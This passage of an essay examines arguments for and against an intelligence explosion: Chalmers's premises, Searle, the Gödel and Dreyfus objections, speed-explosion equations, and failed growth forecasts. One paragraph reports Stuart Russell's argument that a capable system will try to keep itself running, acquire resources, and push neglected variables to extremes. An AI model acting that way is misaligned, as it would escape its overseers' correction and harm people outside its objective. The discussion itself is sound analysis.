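If Chalmers is right to measure intelligence only by behaviour, we can ask whether there will be a singularity without first settling Searle's objection. The argument doesn't rest on definition alone, because we can test the definition against Good's reasoning, which requires machines that produce better and better designs. If a machine's lack of understanding sometimes led to worse designs, this would show up in its behaviour, and Chalmers's measure would count it. If it never affected the designs, it couldn't slow the machines' self-improvement.

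In a 2014 review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Searle argued that a machine without consciousness has no motives. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes his reasoning that a superintelligence could want to destroy us only if its malice was real, and that real malice requires consciousness. Computers might behave as if they had a psychology, he wrote, but they have "no beliefs, desires, and motivations". He therefore dismissed the idea of such machines rising up by themselves and killing everyone.

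Searle's argument works against the idea of a machine that hates people, but Bostrom hadn't relied on such a machine. According to MIRI, Bostrom defined superintelligence without assuming consciousness and considered "true intentionality" irrelevant. Searle found it easy to imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill every human they could recognise. Such robots would be just as deadly without malice. The remaining disagreement is about whether a machine could do great harm that nobody had programmed it to do.

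The AI researcher Stuart Russell explained how this could happen in a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, also a sceptic, and others. He was worried about "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means how well they serve the objective people have given the system. If that objective depends on only some of the variables a system optimises, the system will often push the others to extremes. For example, a system that runs a factory for maximum output might use up a town's water if its objective left out the water supply. Russell added that a capable enough system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with nearly any task. Searle would say that the system does not really "try" to do anything, but the town would still lose its water.

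An intelligence explosion may not require machines with desires, although a similar objection holds that a machine without them has no reason to build a better one. A chess program wins games without wanting to win them, and an engineer's instruction could be enough to start a machine designing its successor. What the machine would aim for in that successor is a separate problem.

Whether a machine can have a mind matters a great deal, however, to anyone who wants to become a machine. Chalmers expects that people who want to match the machines' speed and capacity will probably have to give up their biological brains. One method would be to freeze a patient's brain, record its structure layer by layer and load the result into a computer. The upload might then remember the patient's childhood and tell the same jokes. If consciousness is essentially biological, the patient has died and the upload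 is only a convincing imitation. Her friends couldn't detect this from its behaviour, and defining intelligence by behaviour doesn't settle whether she survived.

Even if the upload is conscious, it may not be her. If the scan leaves her brain unharmed, there are now two conscious beings, and she naturally seems to be the one who still has her body. But if the copy isn't her then, it is hard to see how destroying her brain could make the copy her. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person would survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before trying it.

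### Arguments that machines cannot do the work

Some critics argue that machines will never be able to do what people do, whether or not the machines have minds. Unlike Searle's objection, this would rule out a singularity if it were true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued for it in 1961 using a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel, and Penrose later developed the argument.

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems. In such a system, as Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, explains, a proof is a list of statements in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed logical rule. Gödel considered systems that include basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. He showed how to construct, for any such system F, a statement G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then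 it can't prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas and Penrose used this roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a machine can prove exactly the same arithmetical statements as a human mathematician. The statements it can prove are those of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent, G is true but the machine cannot prove it.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can prove something that the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.
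5. So no machine can match a human mathematician.

The standard reply is that the third step claims too much. The mathematician can show only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To show that G is true, she has to know that F is consistent. This may be easy for a simple system, but F is supposed to capture everything she could ever prove, and would be far too complicated for her to survey. Even experts make mistakes about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege believed that his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. A machine that imitated a mathematician might be inconsistent too, in which case Gödel's theorem places no limit on what it can prove.

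So the argument seems to show only that if a mathematician is equivalent to some consistent machine, she can't prove that machine is consistent. This limits her self-knowledge but doesn't make her better than the machine. Even a sound version of the argument would be far from ruling out an intelligence explosion, because designing a better computer does not seem to require proving one's own Gödel statement. Penrose also attributes the brain's special ability to physical processes, which the non-computational machines in Chalmers's reply could use too.

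Klainerman discusses a related limit, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing discovered in 1936. No procedure can determine, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it is provable. A computer can still search through all the possible proofs in a formal system, and it will eventually find a proof of a given statement if one exists. If none exists, the search may go on for ever. This search is usually too slow to be practical, but AI can make it practical by suggesting promising routes and intermediate steps.

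The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based his argument on human skill. A good driver doesn't consult a list of rules before braking, and an experienced chess player often sees a strong move before working out why it is strong. Against Professional Philosophy's *The myth of artificial intelligence and why it persists* (2023) summarises his view that some human thinking is intuitive, sensitive to context and guided by know-how, and that digital computers cannot do this kind of thinking. When Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, many AI researchers were trying to write down experts' knowledge as explicit rules, and he had good reason to doubt that this would work.

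Neural networks learn from examples, and nobody gives them a list of rules for recognising a face. The computers they run on do follow rules exactly, but these are rules for multiplying and adding numbers. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus can allow for mechanical systems of this kind. Dreyfus's argument is therefore much stronger against one way of building AI than against AI in general.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith made a broader claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argued that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and body in constant exchange with their surroundings, and that no mathematical model can capture such a system well enough to reproduce its behavior. They concluded that, because computers can only run mathematical models, human-level AI is impossible and machines will never master human language.

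It may well be impossible to model a particular person's brain accurately enough to predict what she will say tomorrow, but a machine doesn't have to predict her to do her job. AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any human without a model of a human player's brain. The argument that machines can't match human abilities also assumes that modelling human beings is the only way to match them, and the successes of systems that work differently from people count against this assumption.

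### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is a good test of these critics' claims, since Lucas and Penrose drew their argument from it and mathematicians often describe their work as intuitive. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as if they were scattered at random, becoming rarer as the numbers get larger. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by only about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error stays similarly small for larger numbers.

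The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he compiled all 175,187 files without errors and that a second, independently written checker accepted the proof. Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic released a proof of another famous conjecture, Leslie Valiant's VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications certain formulas require. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it a "warmup" for the P ≠ NP problem. OpenAI released its own proof of VP ≠ VNP later the same day.

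These results count heavily against the expectation, often drawn from Gödel-style arguments, that machines would fall short of good mathematicians in practice. They also count against Landgrebe and Smith, and against any version of Dreyfus's argument that applies to all digital computers. Either a digital system can have intuition, or it can solve the best-known problem in mathematics without it. The results do not refute the Gödel argument itself. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it lies within a single formal system, and Lucas never denied that a machine could find proofs within such a system.

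It is less clear how much credit the machine deserves. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, stresses that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months, and thinks current AI could not have done it alone. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Human guidance isn't always so important. Torres (2026), summarising a *Quanta* report in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

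Klainerman's better objection is that proving theorems is not the creative core of mathematics. In the nineteenth century, Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions, and his theory transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI systems have so far done work like Abel's, and that nobody has shown they can invent concepts as Galois did.

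There is some evidence that AI systems can invent at least the tools for a proof. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper horribly written, but reported that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A new code is a real invention, though a much smaller one than a new branch of algebra. Smaller inventions might be enough for an intelligence explosion. Klainerman doubts this because he expects major advances in AI to need new ideas from people, but a long series of better training methods might not need a mathematician as inventive as Galois.

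Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning on this point. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he expected the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. That is a reasonable worry about the parts of AI research that have quick and reliable tests, such as making a program run faster, but new training methods lack such tests.

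None of this affects Searle's argument, because the man in the room already gives perfect answers. A proof's acceptance by Lean doesn't answer Searle's objection either, because Lean checks only the form of each step. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede point out that this kind of checking doesn't require understanding the ideas in a proof, whereas mathematicians have traditionally wanted proofs they can understand and share.

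The Riemann proof raises a small puzzle for Searle. He held that whatever meaning a computer's symbols seem to have is really in the minds of the people who program and use it. In the Chinese Room, the people outside understand the answers. Mathematicians understand what the Riemann hypothesis means, but when the proof appeared nobody could follow the whole argument, and Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". If the reasoning was in anyone's mind then, it was in Claude's. Searle would answer that it was in nobody's, and that there was only a very long list of symbols in which people might later find an argument. People have already started on that work. According to Rubinstein, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines on 25 November, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

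## Solomonoff and Kurzweil: faster computers, faster progress

Good's explosion requires machines that keep getting more intelligent, but another argument requires only that machines match human researchers and keep getting faster. Once computers do the research that speeds up computers, each gain in speed shortens the wait for the next. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and traces it to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, who published the argument in 1985.

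### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Yudkowsky gave the simplest version in 1996. Suppose human engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and computers as capable as those engineers then take over. Their first doubling takes two years. They now run twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year, the next takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4

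The sum never passes 4, because each term is half of the amount left before 4. Two years remain after the first doubling, one year after the second, and about a day and a half after the tenth, when the computers are 1,024 times as fast as at the start. All later doublings would have to fit into that day and a half. The computers' speed follows the hyperbola in the earlier table of growth curves, which is undefined at four years.

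Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used different numbers and let the number of researchers grow, rather than the speed of each one. He assumed that money spent on AI adds machine researchers to the community of computer scientists, and that a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate. The price of computing was then halving about every four years, so a community twice as large would halve it in two. In symbols:

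dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the community and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, both set to 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending, and A is a constant (about 0.173) that makes the price halve every four years when c is 1. As computing gets cheaper, the budget buys more researchers, who make computing cheaper still, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any budget above zero. If one year's budget at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

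Solomonoff also estimated dates for this. He guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring this down to $100 million by 2025. If $10 million were spent each year from then on, the size of the computer science community would reach infinity about 11 years later, in 2036. Solomonoff wrote that "Infinity is a bit high", and he instead estimated a community at least 100 times as large.

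Solomonoff thought the weakest part of his model was the assumption that the price of computing would keep falling. Past declines had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would be discovered. His second equation also implies that a community of constant size would keep prices falling at a constant rate, but Thorstad points out that the research effort behind Moore's law has had to grow enormously.

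### How much faster each generation has to be

The argument can work even if speed doesn't double each time. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined computers producing the knowledge that makes computers faster. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, as a better circuit and a better algorithm multiply each other's effects. Speed then becomes infinite at a finite date, but he considered this too optimistic, since a new discovery often makes an old one obsolete. Under weaker assumptions, he found that speed grows exponentially if it is proportional to knowledge but, to his surprise, still becomes infinite at a finite date if it is proportional to the square of knowledge.

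Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, restates Moravec's finding in terms of successive generations of machines. Suppose again that the first generation takes two years to produce the second. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the generations take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2 years and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, they take 2, 1/2, 2/9, 1/8 years and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 3.3 years. For the total to be finite, speed has to grow faster than n × log n × log log n and so on, with as many further logarithms as one likes, which is only slightly faster than in the first case.

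This distinction matters less in practice than in mathematics. Even with the slower pattern, which never reaches infinity, after about 15 years the machines would be a thousand times as fast as the first generation. But by then each generation would have to replace the last within 18 hours, which is too little time to build a chip factory.

Physical delays are a problem for every version of the speed explosion, because faster designers shorten the design work but don't make the concrete set sooner. If manufacturing adds six months to every round of Yudkowsky's series, however fast the designers are, the first ten doublings take nine years instead of four. After that, speed doubles about every six months, which is very fast exponential growth but never reaches infinity. Ord shows more generally that growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero.

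Yudkowsky soon distanced himself from the series. In a 1998 message, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, he said it illustrated positive feedback but was not a plausible scenario, because nothing justified continuing the doublings for ever. He thought real events would be more dramatic, since the series left out any increase in intelligence.

### Speed without intelligence

Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent. An engineer who runs a thousand times as fast does a thousand years' work in a year, but it is the kind of work that engineer could have done at normal speed, given enough time. Conversely, each generation of machines might be more intelligent than the last but still take ten years to design the next.

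A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could also occur together. In Chalmers's example, every generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, so both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years. After ten generations, however, the machines are 1,024 times as fast but only about 2.6 times as intelligent. Until almost the end, an observer would notice the increase in speed much more than the increase in intelligence.

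It is hard to say how much extra speed improves ability, because the answer depends on the scale used to measure it. A comparison of chess programs since the 1980s, published on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, found that their ratings rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while their computing power grew exponentially. On the rating scale, this seems to count against the speed explosion. But a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds of winning. There is no known natural unit of intelligence that would settle which scale to use.

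The effect of computers on the wider economy is easier to measure. The economist Robin Hanson noted in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) that computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century, while scientific progress had doubled about every 15 years and consumption per person about every 35. At those rates, computing power grows about 185,000-fold in the time it takes consumption per person to double. A supporter of the speed explosion can reply that computers had so far only assisted researchers, and that the argument applies once computers replace them. That is fair, but it also means that the past growth of computing is weak evidence of what would happen after that point.

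### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution, including the evolution of technology, speeds itself up because each stage provides the methods for creating the next. He also argued that people devote more resources to a technology as it becomes more useful, which speeds up its development further. Any particular method eventually reaches its limits, in his view, but another replaces it and growth continues.

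Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculating machines and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations a second $1,000 would buy. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the last part of this history. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and a sixth technology to take over.

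Kurzweil also claimed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and so on, the tenth brings 10,240 and the total is 20,460. But the doubling is much harder to establish for progress than for computers, because progress has no unit like calculations per second.

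Kurzweil derived his double exponential in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). He supposed that computing power is proportional to knowledge W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. This gives exponential growth. He then added resources for computing that grow exponentially by themselves, which makes the growth doubly exponential. He got the same result from a network effect. If each user of a network gains in proportion to the logarithm of its size, the network's total value is proportional to n log n, and he used

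dW/dt = W + W log W

Moravec had already studied this equation in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He calculated that it gives a double exponential, but that growth at a rate of W raised to any power above 1, even 1.01, eventually reaches infinity. Kurzweil preferred the double exponential because it matched his data and because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world of finite matter and energy.

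The second reason supports rejecting infinity, but not choosing a double exponential, which would also eventually exceed any finite limit. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found a more serious problem in the first derivation. Kurzweil assumes that resources for computing grow at a fixed rate, regardless of how knowledge grows. If knowledge also made the economy grow faster, and so increased those resources, the equations would lead to infinity after all. Kurzweil's own law includes this feedback, since people devote more resources to a technology as it improves, so the finite result seems to come from leaving part of the law out of the equations.

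These curves can't be distinguished from the data either, because three doubling times, each shorter than the last, are compatible with a double exponential, a hyperbola, or a few spurts that happened to come in that order. According to Sandberg, Hanson found that three successive periods of exponential growth fitted the world economy over two million years better than a hyperbola did. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. On this view, growth has been steady for most of history, with two abrupt changes, and a smooth curve hides how rare those changes were.

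### The population curve that reached infinity in 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois made a much better-supported forecast than Kurzweil's, using 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that because people can communicate and cooperate, a large population may grow by a higher percentage than a small one. Their best fit put the population at 179 billion divided by the 0.99 power of the number of years left until 13 November 2026. The typical error was about 7%. They calculated that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the 2026 date to within 30 years.

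The date passed last month, and there are about 8.3 billion people.

| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| November 2026 | no finite value | 8.3 |

Writers disagree about when the curve failed. Sandberg says that population has not fitted it since 1970, *End of the world in 2026?* puts the break around 2000, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994. They are probably using different measures. The growth rate peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, when the curve required it to keep rising. But population was already ahead of the curve by then, and the curve took decades to catch up, so anyone who checked only the totals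 in 1994 would have thought the forecast was doing well.

For most of history, better technology fed more people, who came up with more technology. In the twentieth century, people in richer and better-educated societies began to have fewer children, and the world average fell from about five per woman in the 1960s to a little over two. Technology kept improving, but it no longer produced more people. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes this as a cancelled singularity and suggests that AI might restart the loop, because it could turn money into researchers without waiting for anyone to be born and grow up.

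Machines don't choose to have smaller families, so, as Alexander's point implies, the failure of von Foerster's argument about people doesn't refute an argument about machines. But von Foerster had a plausible mechanism and nearly two thousand years of data, compared with Kurzweil's one century, and he was still wrong within a few decades. A trend continues only while every part of the process behind it keeps working, and the past data couldn't show which part would fail.

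### Curves that flatten

The forecaster Theodore Modis argues that growth of this kind generally follows an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. It looks exponential at first, slows as it approaches a limit, and then levels off. In the standard equation, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit has been reached. At 1% of the limit, the rate is still 99% of its initial value, and at half the limit it is 50%. Early measurements are therefore almost useless for determining where the limit is, or whether there is one.

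Modis collected turning points in the history of life and technology and estimated how much complexity each added. According to Sandberg, he found that a very long S-curve fitted them best, with the present near the middle, where change stops accelerating and begins to slow. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of change was doubling every decade. Modis replied that the data points were not independent and that Kurzweil's method was faulty.

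The same list supported opposite conclusions, which is unsurprising because someone has to decide what counts as a turning point, and recent events are easier to remember and can seem more important than they turn out to be. Sandberg also mentions an equation by Gerald Hawkins, based on five data points, in which fundamental changes in human thought come faster and faster until 2053. Modis's curve has the same weakness as Kurzweil's, so it gives little reason to think progress is about to slow down.

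The general objection that growth follows an S-curve and eventually levels off is stronger. Kurzweil accepts this for each separate technology, but says that a new S-curve begins as the old one flattens. Transistors took over from vacuum tubes in this way, but that doesn't guarantee that the next technology will have a successor. Ord has a better reply, that the curve may flatten only at a very high level. If AI capabilities levelled off at a million times their present level, a hyperbola might still describe nearly the whole rise accurately.

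We would then need an independent estimate of the limit. There is reason to think the limit on speed is high, because neurons fire at most several hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times. Sandberg puts the physical limit on information storage at about 10⁴³ bits for an object of one kilogram and one metre, far more than any existing computer can store. Chalmers also thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to physical limits. These hardware limits leave room for much faster machines, but they don't show that engineers can keep finding ways to use that room or that intelligence has an equally distant limit.

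### The forecasts so far

Several of these writers gave dates, which Chalmers listed in 2010 along with his own.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | Singularity by 2021 | Wrong, and withdrawn before 2010 |
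| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by about 2030 | Open |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Surprised by human-level AI within three decades; more likely than not before 2100 | Open |

Vinge's record is a little worse than the table suggests. In the abstract of his paper, also published as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he expected the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023. Hal Finney noted in *Re: Hans Moravec* (1999) that Moravec had expected in 1988 that a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough for human-level AI before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would catch up by 2030, but in 1999 was predicting human-level machines by 2040.

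The two predictions that clearly failed were both too early, and in 2010 it would have been reasonable to expect the rest to fail in the same way, as Chalmers did. He thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so extrapolating hardware trends was a poor guide. Sixteen years later, after a mathematician working with Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, Kurzweil's date looks much less extravagant. People still dispute whether such systems match an average person across all intellectual tasks, but the outcome that would have surprised Chalmers now looks more likely than it did when he wrote.

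If Kurzweil turns out to be right about 2030, this will support his method of forecasting when human-level AI arrives. It won't show whether progress then speeds up as Solomonoff's equations imply, because those equations describe what happens after machines can replace the researchers. Yudkowsky's forecast is the only one in the table that gave a date for the explosion itself, and he had already given up the argument behind it.

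## Chalmers's argument from proportional gains

In 2010 Chalmers gave an argument for superintelligence that doesn't depend on trends in hardware. He set it out as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon after be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, absent defeaters.
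3. If there is AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, there will soon after be superintelligence, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters.

By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. He chose these long periods to make the premises easier to accept. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran a symposium of 26 commentaries on the paper. By Chalmers's count, about four commentators fully endorsed the singularity, seven fully rejected it, and most of the others were sympathetic. Robin Hanson thought the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores (about three points a decade) and continued cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that three points a decade is only 90 points in 300 years, much less than the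 gap in intelligence between a mouse and a human.

A defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers didn't define it as anything that prevents a singularity, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial. If engineers know how to build a better machine and decide not to, that is a defeater, but if they try and don't know how, that counts against the argument. Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could be classified either way. This is a weakness, because if a permanent shortage of chips counts as a defeater, the argument could be sound even if a singularity never happens.

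### Brains, evolution and the first premise

Chalmers gives two arguments for human-level AI. The first is about emulating a brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, in that its parts interact according to physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. Because he measures intelligence by behaviour, the emulation would be human-level AI even if Searle's objection to strong AI is correct.

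The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate. Chalmers replied that he expected scientists to be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He says these are guesses, but because his premise allows centuries, a critic who rejects it on grounds of complexity has to believe that 300 years of neuroscience would not be enough.

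The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that our own existence tells us little about how difficult it was for intelligence to evolve. If intelligent life evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still look back on a history of successful evolution, just as we do, and might wrongly conclude that evolving intelligence is easy.

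Shulman and Bostrom answered that octopuses evolved considerable intelligence separately from our ancestors, which is evidence that at least the early stages are not extremely unlikely. They also discussed a principle on which your own existence is evidence for hypotheses with many observers, and so for the view that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to that principle but decided to rely mainly on emulation and give evolution a secondary role.

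### Human-level AI in December 2026

AI has since come close to the human level by a different route. Chalmers had listed machine learning as a possible method, along with direct programming, which he doubted would work. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society (2026) points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* that neither man gave a definition or a test. The term was once confined to technical papers, and Musser says in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that its meaning has slipped.

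The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions, so the system has to work out the goal and how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. It seems to have lost points with the standard software mostly because it forgot its earlier reasoning, rather than because it failed to understand.

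In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026), the education commentator Bauschard called Astra "proto-AGI". He accepted that it was a major advance but did not think the evidence showed human-level intelligence across the full range of real life or in open-ended invention. Two months later AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which partly answers his doubt about invention. People still directed the work. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes researchers who set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results.

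Chalmers only requires a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and an average human doesn't decide the direction of mathematical research either. It is still unclear whether these systems' abilities are broad enough, because nobody has tested them on everything an average person does with their mind over a year. But the premise allows centuries for such a system to appear, and after 16 years it is hard to believe the premise will prove false.

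These systems also don't fit Chalmers's three stages well. They passed nearly every human at some kinds of mathematics before people agreed that they matched an average human overall. By the time a system reaches the average human level in its weakest area, it may be far above the best human in many others, so there may never be a machine that is simply as intelligent as a person.

### Extending the method

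The second premise depends on an extendible method, a method of producing intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Chalmers argues that an extendible method will produce human-level AI, either directly or through an intermediate stage, that people will soon be able to extend this method, and that extending it will produce AI above the human level.

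Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible. Chalmers points out that getting better at it would not make our babies geniuses. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate emulation of an average brain is only more like that average brain. It might help indirectly, since researchers could speed up the emulation, run many copies and experiment on them in ways they couldn't on a person. Programs and learning algorithms, however, can nearly always be improved.

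The AI researcher Toby Walsh, whom Roman Yampolskiy quotes in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), cited Chalmers's remark about learning algorithms as an example of confusing the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. A machine might be excellent at diagnosing illnesses but unable to build a better diagnostic machine. The distinction is important, but Chalmers said that "we" would improve the algorithm, and human engineers have already shown that they can do that. Walsh's objection is much stronger against the third premise, which requires the machines to make the improvements themselves.

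Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, objected to extendible methods in general. According to Awret's (2012) *Introduction* to the symposium, McDermott argued that hardware breakthroughs are discontinuous and unpredictable, so nobody can count on the next one. In *Theorem (informal statement)*, McDermott (2012) also announced the result that there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. Roughly, P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly even when they are large, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different.

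Even if the theorem is correct, it doesn't seem to threaten the second premise. No program can play perfect chess quickly on boards of every size, but programs play far better than any human on an ordinary board. Similarly, an AI system can far exceed human ability without solving every hard problem efficiently. Chalmers replied to McDermott that the second premise needs only a small, finite extension, from the average human to a little above the best. He didn't expect any single method to lead all the way to superintelligence, because he thought more intelligent systems would keep finding new methods.

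### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers bases the third premise on Good's reasoning, with the missing assumption about the size of the gains written in. Suppose that people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, and that this is the best they can do. If design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine can design something 10% better than the best that people could design. That was the machine itself, so its successor is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times as intelligent as people. The same reasoning applies to the successor:

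1. There is a machine more intelligent than its creator by some fixed ratio.
2. Whenever a machine exceeds its creator by this ratio, it can create a machine that exceeds it by at least the same ratio.
3. Absent defeaters, each machine does what it is able to do.
4. A long enough series of such machines ends in superintelligence.
5. So, absent defeaters, there will be superintelligence.

The argument uses mathematical induction, in which something is true of every member of a series because it is true of the first and, whenever it is true of one member, it is also true of the next. The second line is the one that needs defending. It depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

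Chalmers uses 100 times human intelligence as an illustrative threshold for superintelligence. Gains of 10% per generation pass it in the 49th generation, at about 107 times human intelligence. His example of how the thesis could fail is a series of shrinking gains (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), which levels off about 21% above the starting level. The table sets human intelligence at 1, and its middle column adds a case in which each gain is 1% smaller than the last (10%, 9.9%, 9.8% and so on).

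| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is 1% smaller than the last | Each gain is half of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 42 | 1.21 |
| 65 | 490 | 102 | 1.21 |
| Upper limit | none | about 17,000 | about 1.21 |

The proportionality thesis is false in both the middle and last columns, but in the middle column the series still passes 100, only 16 generations later than with constant gains. So whether diminishing returns refute the argument depends on how fast they diminish. Chalmers doubts that the thesis holds for all possible systems and to infinity, but says it only has to hold for one kind of system, over perhaps 100 generations.

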